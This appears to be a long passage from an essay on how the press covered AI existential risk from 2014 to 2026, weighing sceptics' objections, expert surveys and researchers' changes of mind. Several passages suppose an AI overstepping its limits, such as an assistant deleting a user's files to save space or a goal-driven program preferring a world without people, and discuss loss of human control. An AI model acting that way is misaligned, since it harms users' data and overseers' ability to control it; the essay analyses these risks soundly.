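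For more recent years, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* counted which dangers the press covered in 31,252 articles, published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, the category that includes effects on employment, received the most coverage. So talk of extinction did not crowd them out, even around 2023, when it peaked. But the researchers could download only 17.5 per cent of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, and the rest may have been different.

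Governments are a harder case, because parliamentary time is scarcer than space on a website. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the version of the distraction argument that critics revived in 2023. Those critics argued that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that do not exist. For each of these four effects, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

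Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of these claims. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and funders continued to support organisations that work on it. The British government's AI safety summit did emphasise existential risk, but they thought this was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit focuses on warming rather than local air pollution.

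Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. A few laws also can't show what legislators would have done with more time. Swoboda and colleagues also conceded that reducing present harms and reducing existential risk sometimes compete. Removing biased and abusive material from training data is a sensible way to reduce present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to lower that risk.

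Nobody has done a similar study of governments between 2014 and 2017, but at least the House of Commons inquiry stayed focused on nearer harms.

### Would readers in 2015 have reacted differently?

ChatGPT had been available for more than a year when the Zurich experiments took place. Participants had read about deepfakes and biased software, and many had probably used AI at work, so five headlines were unlikely to change their opinions. In 2015 few people had knowingly used an AI system more capable than a phone's voice assistant, so an alarming story could have had more influence on what they thought AI was about.

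Their opinions about jobs were firmer, though. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, far more Americans expected intelligent machines to hurt jobs than worried about a threat to human existence. If killer-robot stories had been driving out concern about work, that gap should have been smaller. This argument doesn't extend to bias and privacy. Far fewer people had heard of biased algorithms in 2015, and a little-known harm is easier to crowd out than job losses, which people have feared since the 1960s. So Ng may have chosen the nearer harm that was least likely to be overlooked.

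Unlike the tabloids, Hoes and Gilardi also used sober headlines without pictures, and by 2024 readers knew that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed warnings about extinction. The experiments can't show whether a tabloid story with a Terminator at the top would hold readers' attention better than these headlines did or persuade them less.

### The accusation of whitewashing

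Ng's later charge needs evidence of intent, such as a memo or a former colleague's account showing that someone chose to talk about killer robots to avoid talking about jobs. Ng offered none in public, although he had worked at Google and Baidu and was well placed to hear of such decisions.

The best-known warners' own writing does not fit the charge well. Hawking's May 2014 article and the research document attached to the 2015 open letter both discussed jobs before superintelligence, so the warners were probably not trying to hide the subject of jobs.

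A financial interest in automation also did not reliably lead people to talk about doom. During Musk and Zuckerberg's quarrel in July 2017, Gizmodo pointed out that both men stood to benefit greatly from machines that take over jobs. Yet Musk was predicting catastrophe, while Zuckerberg was calling such predictions irresponsible. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since worried people tend to ask for more of it. This is a good argument against the idea of a deliberate industry-wide strategy, but a weaker one against the temptation Ng described to The Ringer. A researcher who gets an awkward conference question about truck drivers' jobs may well find it more comfortable to talk about killer robots, and there would be no written record of that motive.

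## Does a misleading headline count against the risk argument?

When Ng shared his Fusion interview on Google+ in 2015, he wrote that enough thoughtful AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, had criticised "the hype about evil killer robots or 'superintelligence'" for him to hope that "we can finally lay that argument to rest". Ng moves from criticism of hype to the dismissal of an argument, and he treats killer robots and superintelligence as the same thing. A researcher can expose hype by comparing a news story with what the program does. To refute an argument, someone has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow, and complaints about the press do neither.

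Readers of LessWrong discussed Ng's interview with Fusion in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI, a machine whose goals are bad for people.) One reader thought people kept confusing three questions: whether Hollywood had the danger right, whether such machines were near, and whether high intelligence can go with any goal, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds. Ng had clearly answered no to the first two, but the reader could not tell what he thought about the third, and the interview does not settle it.

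Ng's two named allies did not fully support him either. Another reader in the thread summarised a video in which LeCun agreed with Musk that important problems would arise once human-level AI was near. LeCun thought people should discuss them but not act yet, because there was some risk, though less than the public believed. Bengio later signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. LeCun moved the other way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites him as believing that the probability of such a catastrophe is effectively zero.

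Some critics addressed the risk argument directly. Brooks treated hostile film robots and badly aligned goals as separate ideas and rejected both, and Littman cited the limits of computation to argue against an intelligence explosion. But four simpler objections are easier to repeat, and each can sound like an answer to both the film and the argument.

### "Machines are not becoming conscious or evil"

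Ng doubted that software would turn evil or become sentient. That is a good objection to the plot of Terminator, in which Skynet attacks after it becomes self-aware, but it doesn't count against the risk argument, which requires neither consciousness nor malice.

The fullest reply is the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute sympathised with AI researchers who roll their eyes at headlines about Hawking and the "rise of robots", and wrote that such stories neatly sum up "the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about". It then offered three comparisons. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The builders of a dam don't hate the ants whose nest they flood. Nobody running from a heat-seeking missile would be comforted to hear that machines can't have goals. The missile is the most useful comparison because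 it shows that a machine can have a goal merely in the sense that its behaviour steers towards some result.

Ng's best defence is that he used "evil" loosely, to mean harmful aims of any kind. Speech-to-text software has no aims worth worrying about, and he was right that nothing his company shipped in 2015 would threaten humanity. But the risk argument is about machines far more capable than the software of 2015.

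Ng's better objection was that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. A LessWrong reader noticed that this was separate from all three of the confused questions. A danger can be real even if researchers can do nothing useful about it. But the research document attached to the 2015 open letter had proposed something to do, and it built on Ng's own earlier work with Russell.

### "Intelligence is not autonomy"

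In a December 2014 essay, Etzioni said pessimists believe that a smart computer "will create its own goals, and have its own will". He replied that a calculator does not start making its own calculations, and that IBM's Watson, which had beaten people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did not want to play *Wheel of Fortune*. The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reproduced the essay at length.

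This objection applies to *The Terminator*, where Skynet decides for itself to destroy humanity, but not to the risk argument, in which people supply the goal and the machine only has to choose the steps.

In *Etzioni*, SeekingEternity (2014) linked to the essay on LessWrong and asked if there was significant reason to think Etzioni wrong. Another reader replied that a tool is only one loop of code away from being an agent. A problem-solving program receives a goal and a description of the situation, and returns the action it rates best. A few more lines of code carry out that action, describe the new situation and run the program again, until it reaches the goal. The loop doesn't make the program more intelligent, but nobody approves each step. The reader imagined telling a powerful enough program to make the trains run on time, and finding that it rated a world without people best.

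A third reader pointed out that such a machine would not need to invent a final goal, because "the will we give it is perfectly adequate" to do the damage. It would need to set its own intermediate goals, but a machine that couldn't do that would be too weak to worry about.

Etzioni also had a defender in the thread, who shared the others' fears but thought they had not shown rigorously that general intelligence and autonomy go together. The defender asked whether Etzioni wasn't right that people shouldn't equate the two. Etzioni was right about that. His distinction shows that engineers add autonomy and could choose not to. If they all left it out, very intelligent programs would only answer questions, which would close the most direct route to a disaster.

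By 2026, engineers had decided to add it. An AI agent is a language model inside a loop much like the one described on LessWrong. The model proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a program. Other software carries out the step, and the model receives the result and proposes the next one. Agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Her comment was published with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies.

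These agents still get their goals from people, as Etzioni expected, and none of them has to want anything the way a person wants to win a quiz. His comparison is still sound as an account of what intelligence is. But it is now a much weaker reason for calm, because companies have found that customers will pay for a program that does the job rather than one that explains how to do it. Etzioni had seen the problem himself when he described a laptop assistant that was told to save space and had enough freedom to do it by deleting his data.

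### "It is centuries away"

Even if true, this objection would only make the subject less urgent. It would not refute the film plot or the risk argument. Ng himself allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. According to the Future of Life Institute, he did care about AI safety but gave priority to nearer problems because he expected powerful AI later than the institute's supporters did.

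Etzioni made a far bolder claim about timing in his 2014 essay. He wrote that the emergence of "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was "far less likely than an asteroid striking the earth and annihilating us". If an asteroid that large arrives about once in 100 million years, the chance of one in any 25 years is:

25 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00000025

That is one in four million, and he thought full AI was much less likely than that. If he wasn't joking, he was more confident than anyone had grounds to be. The following years also produced evidence against that confidence, some of it from a survey of his own.

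The more careful version of the objection is that powerful AI was probably decades away and could wait. Muehlhauser's reply, in his World Economic Forum article, was that the safety research might take several decades too, and he compared it with managing climate change. Whether there is time to wait then depends on the chance that the machine arrives before the research is finished. Dates given by AI researchers allow a rough estimate. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked authors at two leading AI conferences when computers would match or beat an ordinary worker in most professions. Their median answers were 2035 for a 10 per cent chance and 2061 for a 50 per cent chance. Suppose that safety research begun in 2017 takes 30 years, and that the probability rises evenly between those two dates. The chance that the machine comes first, by 2047,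 is then:

10% + 40% × (2047 − 2035) ÷ (2061 − 2035) ≈ 28%

The 30-year figure is a guess, and a machine that can do most jobs falls short of superintelligence. But the researchers Walsh surveyed predicted later dates than those in earlier surveys, and even if they were right, waiting would have been a considerable risk.

The best answer on Ng's side is that early work might be wasted, since nobody in 2015 knew how such a machine would be designed. Many researchers seem to have agreed. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers discussed by Slate Star Codex, many accepted that badly chosen goals could be dangerous, but 41 per cent thought work on the problem was less valuable than work on the field's other problems, 22 per cent thought it much less valuable, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Someone can reasonably give this work a low priority while accepting every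 step of the risk argument.

Both sides also cited history, which has examples to suit either. The Future of Life Institute noted that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the same article, the institute conceded that experts have also been too optimistic, and mentioned the flying cars and fusion power that people were still waiting for.

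The events of the past few years are more informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers were asked in 2022 when machines would have an even chance of matching people at most tasks. Their median answer was 2060, and in a survey a year later it was 2047. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement from July 2026, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

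No AI has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so these developments don't prove the risk argument. But it is now very hard to defend the estimate that the machines the argument is about are "centuries" away.

### "The people warning are not AI researchers"

In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015), the writer Ramez Naam discussed the warnings by Musk, Hawking and Gates. He had briefed Gates while working at Microsoft and said he had great respect for all three. But he wrote that "none of them are AI researchers" and turned to people who were, beginning with Etzioni.

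Naam was right about the three men, but that doesn't refute the film or the argument, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who repeats it. His sample of people warning about AI was also incomplete. Stuart Russell had co-written the article that the press treated as Hawking's, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered Naam with a list of specialists who had made strong statements about superintelligence. The list included only full professors with many highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, the audience at the Puerto Rico meeting in January 2015 laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the belief that only Luddites who knew little about AI were worried.

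Naam's approach still has some merit. Some premises of the risk argument are technical, such as how hard it would be for a system to improve itself. Musk and Hawking had no special knowledge of that, and a reader who can't judge such a premise can sensibly ask what specialists think. But the specialists' opinion supports the objection only if they think the premise is false.

By 2026, many of the people giving the warnings were specialists. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, after an Anthropic researcher warned of human extinction, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

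Some of those worried about AI have estimated the chance of extinction, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three examples. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thought the chance within ten years was above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not slow down together. These estimates vary widely, depend on different conditions, and are personal judgements rather than measurements. Sceptics may also suspect that employees of AI companies like to think their work is very important. But sceptics can no longer say that the people who are worried have never built an AI system.

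### What bad coverage does discredit

A misleading story can be evidence about the press, about public opinion, and occasionally about AI. It is rarely evidence about the risk argument, for a reason that the standard rule for updating odds makes clear:

odds after a story = odds before × (chance of the story if the danger is real ÷ chance of the story if it is not)

Tabloids would have run the Facebook chatbot story in 2017 whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, because they could compare the chatbots to Skynet. Since the story was about equally likely to appear either way, it should hardly have changed a reader's opinion. Suppose it did, and a reader raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. On learning that the story was false, that reader should have gone back to 5 per cent. Dropping to 1 per cent would repeat the mistake in the other direction,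 because learning that the story was false gives no more information about the danger than the story itself did.

The rule does count against people who use the alarm itself as evidence. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of that outcome. The poll followed a series of warnings from people in the industry. Politicians have good reason to care about such a result, but anyone who cites the warnings and then the poll as further support is probably counting some of the same evidence twice. The same is true of anyone who cites twenty websites that copied a story from one another.

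Bad coverage also discredits the examples it uses. Facebook's negotiating programs don't show that machines were already slipping out of control. Reporters who badly wanted a rogue AI in July 2017 found nothing stronger than two programs bargaining over items such as hats, which is mild evidence that the danger was not close then. We can infer little from this about 2026, and nothing about what a much more capable machine would do with a badly chosen goal.

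### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

Expert opinion is better evidence than public alarm, provided someone asks the experts the right question. In March 2016, the researchers' society AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people it has honoured for significant and usually long-standing contributions to the field. Eighty of them (41 per cent) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Walsh lists the distinguished researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Peter Norvig and Rodney Brooks among those who replied.

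There was one question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. They answered as follows:

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
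| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity" among the people who should really know. But he had not asked the Fellows about threats. He drew his conclusion from their dates by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and adding the 67.5 per cent who gave such dates to the 25 per cent who said never.

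Only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" ruled out danger from superintelligence. The other 60 said it would come, and any of them could have thought it would be wonderful, disastrous or anything in between. Six expected it within 25 years, which also makes Etzioni's comparison with the asteroid look reckless, since full AI would presumably have to arrive before a machine that outdid the best human brains.

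Magazine editors often write the headlines, so Etzioni may not have chosen this one. By November 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the article, it had a milder headline saying that most experts considered AI less of a threat than readers might think. That was still a claim about danger, although the survey covered only dates.

Other publications made the finding sound stronger. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, which had the subtitle "Not much" and a picture caption about Skynet, reported that 92 per cent of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. It did not mention that this horizon was only 25 years away, but it did reprint some of the Fellows' comments. One Fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries but did not think it impossible. Another called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the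 Donald Trump of AI.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Russell, who had taken part in the survey, replied to Etzioni's MIT Technology Review article in the same magazine. They wrote that Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of AI safety as an expert who saw no threat. Bostrom might have been misread in the same way, because he had written that the dates in his own expert survey were probably too early.

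Dafoe and Russell mainly argued that the case for risk does not depend on when a breakthrough comes. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore catastrophic climate risks that were more than 25 years away. They also rejected his complaint that the pessimists forget the benefits of AI, comparing it to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might one day be cheap. They noted that Bostrom had written enthusiastically about what people could do with AI if they kept control of it.

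Dafoe and Russell also disputed Etzioni's survey evidence. Etzioni had criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of researchers, and presented his own results as a refutation. But in the surveys that Bostrom ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, more than half of respondents thought that even human-level AI was more than 25 years away from having a 50 per cent chance of existing. It was therefore unsurprising that most of the Fellows Etzioni surveyed thought superintelligence would take more than 25 years. Dafoe and Russell joked that his headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was "inevitable". That headline would also overstate the results, because experts can expect superintelligence without thinking that nothing could stop it.

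Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about danger. Dafoe and Russell wrote that he surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This does answer Etzioni's subtitle, but less strongly than Dafoe and Russell made it sound. Only 29 of the 100 replied, according to Walsh, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. "On balance bad" also covers many outcomes that would not threaten humanity. Muehlhauser had reported in 2014 that the most-cited researchers gave an average probability of 8 per cent for an existential catastrophe alone.

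Walsh found faults in both surveys. The largest group among Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialised area whose researchers try to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. This group had a higher response rate (64 per cent, against 31 per cent overall) and typically expected human-level AI sooner than the others. Etzioni sensibly tried to find out whether the rest of the field was more cautious, but Walsh thought his question was ambiguous and its four possible answers too coarse to support much of a conclusion.

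Etzioni had the better sample of eminent researchers, with 80 replies to Bostrom's 29, but Bostrom asked better questions. Etzioni showed that senior people in the field did not expect superintelligence soon. None of them chose "in the next 10 years", and they were right, because no system had met Bostrom's definition when that period ended in March 2026. More importantly, Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's survey could not support his headline.

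Etzioni replied below their article on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison of Bostrom with Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He said all three agreed that scientists should use data to judge statements about AI risk, and described his own article as offering "unique data on this topic". The article did offer such data on timing, but not on risk, and he did not defend drawing conclusions about risk from data on timing. Of their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell".

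He also wrote that they all agreed that "the media has misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work". This was a significant change from his article, which had blamed Bostrom for the coverage. If he had taken that position in September, he could have criticized the headlines without judging whether Bostrom was right.

A week later, Nature World News turned the exchange into another killer-robot story, under the headline "Robots Could Threaten the Future of Humanity, Experts Warn". It opened the article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with robot uprisings in popular culture and told readers that "what used to be fodder for movies is likely to be a reality". Dafoe and Russell had not mentioned robots, and had written that the risk need not come from a malevolent, conscious machine.

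### What later surveys asked

Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 have asked very different questions. The project behind AI Impacts' *FAQ* asked researchers for dates and probabilities in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and results of the project's 2023 question about extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London instead asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words, and published the answers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Sandle reports the newest survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026).

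| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people working in AI | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median 2040 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI Fellows | When superintelligence will arrive | 67.5% said in more than 25 years |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI and 101 robotics researchers | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Medians 2061 and 2065 |
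| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 researchers | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Reported by Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | Pace of frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping it |

The AI Impacts result comes closest to answering the question in Etzioni's headline. A median of 5 per cent means at least half the respondents put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent or more. A minority gave much higher figures, which is why the mean was more than three times the median. It would be misleading to say that few of these researchers saw a threat, even though few expected disaster.

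Answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording and on who takes part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when they forecast the automation of all labour instead of machines that could do most professions. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the median was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are more worried than most, just as people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence expect it sooner.

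O'Donovan and colleagues objected to the whole approach of treating researchers as people who can see the future, and noted that the organisation behind the 2023 survey has a particular interest in existential risk. In their own results, the most common worries were malicious use of AI (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). One respondent said they feared how people would use much stupider machines, not a rogue one like HAL or Skynet. Most respondents (87 per cent) thought the benefits of AI outweighed or matched the risks.

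These useful findings support Ng's view that the profession has more pressing concerns. But the team's article about them on Responsible AI UK's website, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, has the further heading "Our survey suggests not", which repeats Etzioni's mistake. The team had asked what worried people most, and people who worry most about something else may still be concerned about an existential threat.

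The 3 per cent also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4 per cent of answers were about whether AI will do what people want (alignment) and whether people can stop it (control), which are the central questions in the risk argument. The two categories add up to about 7 per cent, roughly the same as for jobs, although some answers may have been counted in both. The team invited almost 100,000 people and analysed answers from 4,260, so people with strong opinions of any kind may be over-represented.

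Their survey closed in July 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming unaided. The researchers in the survey Sandle described had seen that happen, and he concluded that unease about the pace of AI had spread well beyond safety campaigners. His figure can't be compared directly with Etzioni's, because a researcher might want to slow AI down to protect jobs or prevent cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely. Measuring how opinion on the risk argument has changed would require asking AAAI Fellows the same questions again: when they expect superintelligence, how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe, and which premise they reject if they think it won't.

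## How much of the dismissal came from the coverage?

A researcher who is sick of robot pictures may reject a good argument about AI risk, but this probably does not explain most of the scepticism of 2014 to 2017. If it did, the scepticism should have begun with the alarming coverage, few people who hated the coverage should have taken the risk seriously, and the sceptics should have softened as the coverage improved. The evidence does not fit these expectations well. But the coverage did influence what the sceptics argued about, and probably how scornful they sounded.

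### What they thought before the warnings

LeCun told Piatetsky "I don't really believe in the singularity" in an interview on 20 February 2014, eight weeks before Hawking and his co-authors published their article. He said people would eventually build machines to rival humans in intelligence, but he doubted the Singularity because of the S-curve argument that he repeated to IEEE Spectrum a year later. He also said that exponential growth would not be enough, because the Singularity assumes an asymptote, a date by which the curve rises without limit.

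Three textbook curves show the difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machine intelligence x starts at 1:

| Curve | Growth of x per year | x after 1 year | x after 2 years | x after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.5 × x × (1 − x ÷ 10) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Exponential | 0.5 × x | 1.6 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| Asymptotic | 0.5 × x² | 2.0 | infinite | – |

In the sigmoid, the term in brackets slows growth. LeCun called this kind of slowing "damping or friction" and complained that futurists leave it out. Bostrom called much the same thing "recalcitrance", but his book did not go on sale until July.

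So LeCun had a considered objection to an intelligence explosion before Musk or Hawking spoke about AI risk. But Piatetsky didn't ask him about badly specified goals, so the interview shows only that he already doubted one part of the risk argument. Bad coverage also existed by then. LeCun was already complaining about hype in 2013, and the first *Terminator* film came out in 1984.

At the end of August 2014, a few weeks after Musk's tweet comparing AI to nukes, Ng told Forbes that when he first joined Stanford, the big dreams of human-like machines had "turned off" his interest because he didn't think they were feasible. He had since become more hopeful, after seeing evidence that much of human intelligence might come from a single learning algorithm, but he said he was "very far away" from building something like that. If he remembered correctly, he had been more sceptical before the warnings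 than during them.

Etzioni's early work suggests otherwise. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) asked how to keep machines from "causing us harm in the process of obeying our orders". One of its examples, a program that deletes files to save space, was an early version of a story Etzioni told at Stevens in 2017.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule protects some condition C, such as "every file is either on the disk or backed up on tape", and it overrides human orders. A plan with n steps obeys the rule if:

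C is true at the start → C is true after each of steps 1, 2, …, n

A "restore" rule is weaker because the program may break C along the way if it restores C by the end, and an order can override the rule. Before adding a step to its plan, the program checks whether the step would break a dont-disturb rule. If deleting a file would break one, the program can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If neither works, it refuses the order.

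Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that this only works for a program that knows everything relevant about its surroundings and is the only thing changing them. They also wrote that a mind like those of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots was "not yet within our grasp". So twenty years before the dispute, Etzioni already believed that an obedient machine could do serious damage and that human-like machines were some way off.

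In December 2014, in the extracts on the University of Washington site, he chose a different target, "the popular dystopian vision of AI". The coverage seems more likely to have changed his argument than the other two men's, although it may have changed only his choice of subject.

Etzioni also had a professional reason to respond to the alarm about AI. According to Scientific American, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute partly to counter messages that AI could threaten humanity. Allen chose Etzioni to run it in September 2013, before any of the famous warnings, according to the *Oren Etzioni* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

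### Tegmark and Russell

Max Tegmark disliked the coverage at least as much as LeCun did. In a 2015 essay for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers a question each year, he listed eight "ill-informed views" that he thought were nearly drowning out calls for sober research, starting with "scaremongering". He wrote that fear sells advertising and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without "a picture of a gun-toting robot". He invited readers to look at the 2015 open letter and wonder how the media could have called it "apocalyptic" within a day.

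Six of Tegmark's other seven "ill-informed views" were reasons not to worry. The seventh was that humans deserve to be replaced, and he suggested asking any parent about that. Some people thought machines could never outdo human brains. Tegmark, a physicist, answered that a brain is made of quarks and electrons arranged to compute, and that no law of physics prevents a better arrangement. Others doubted this would happen in their lifetimes, and he replied that most of the AI researchers at his institute's conference put the odds above 50 per cent. To those who thought machines could not control people, he replied that people control tigers by being smarter rather than stronger.

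Tegmark had helped to found the institute that published the letter, so he had a cause to defend. Stuart Russell is a better comparison with LeCun, because he was an AI researcher who was just as tired of the pictures. When Fortson interviewed him for The Times around the release of *Human Compatible* in 2019, Russell said he would not talk "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". He had good reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher* reported his interview with the journal *Science* as a warning that "great robot overlords" were coming to enslave people, before correcting "enslave" to "enfeeble". A newspaper had also recently put a Terminator next to a review of his book.

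None of this made Russell less worried. He told Fortson that humanity was on a fast bus heading off a cliff, and he expected superintelligent machines within his child's lifetime, which Fortson took to mean 70 or 80 years. He agreed with Ng about consciousness, but this did not reassure him as it did Ng. He said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because he would have no idea where to start.

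Fortson thought it "a tad ironic" that Russell objected to Terminators, since Russell had released *Slaughterbots* in 2017, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill student protesters. The two positions are compatible, because Russell was warning about weapons that he considered already possible and that don't need minds of their own. But he was evidently willing to frighten people with a film he thought was accurate.

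Tegmark and Russell show that a person can hate the coverage and still accept the argument, but two examples can't show how common that was. Some other researchers paid such stories little attention. The BBC's *Why Terminator*, which coincided with another film in the series in 2019, quoted Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, who said she skipped over the film stills as she would adverts. A colleague, Professor Lawrence, said he assumed the articles were clickbait. Stories that researchers don't read may still annoy them, but are unlikely to change their views on superintelligence.

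### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

In January 2016 Yoshua Bengio sounded much like LeCun and Ng. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI, and that machines were "still so stupid" that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He rejected rapid self-improvement on technical grounds, because programs learned slowly, from millions of examples, and got better only at very specialised tasks. He also complained that journalists liked stories about someone in a garage with an amazing idea, and that companies liked to say AI was almost here.

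But when Knight asked if it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio answered, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." Editors could exaggerate researchers' scepticism as easily as their fears, and the line under the magazine's headline was far more dismissive than Bengio's answer. It said that people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines "are misunderstanding the state of computer science".

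The next day, V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, wrote on LessWrong that Bengio had joined Ng and LeCun as a public sceptic. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute replied that the three were sceptical in different ways. She said Ng thought it was useless to predict more than five years ahead, whereas LeCun and Bengio thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people working on its long-term safety. David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, added that he had discussed the risk with Bengio several times and that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved" on it, which he called progress without giving details. If he was right, all three were becoming more sympathetic while the Terminator pictures were still common. A year later Bengio attended the institute's conference at Asilomar (Conn 2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*).

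Bengio's views changed substantially in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained why he had put the danger aside for so long. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The programs in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and he expected future machines to work so differently that nobody could yet design safety measures for them. He read Russell's book before publication and understood the argument "intellectually", but he kept "looking the other way". His reasons were similar to Ng's, and he didn't mention the press among them.

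ChatGPT changed his mind. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 impressed him more. He thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90 per cent confidence. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that such a machine would automatically outdo people, because computers can share what they learn far faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second.

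Hinton, another founder of deep learning, gave similar reasons for changing his mind. He had long believed that neural networks were inferior to the brain and that AI might take 50 years to outsmart people. In 2023 he tentatively shortened that estimate to between 5 and 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Brown reported that Hinton left Google that May, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

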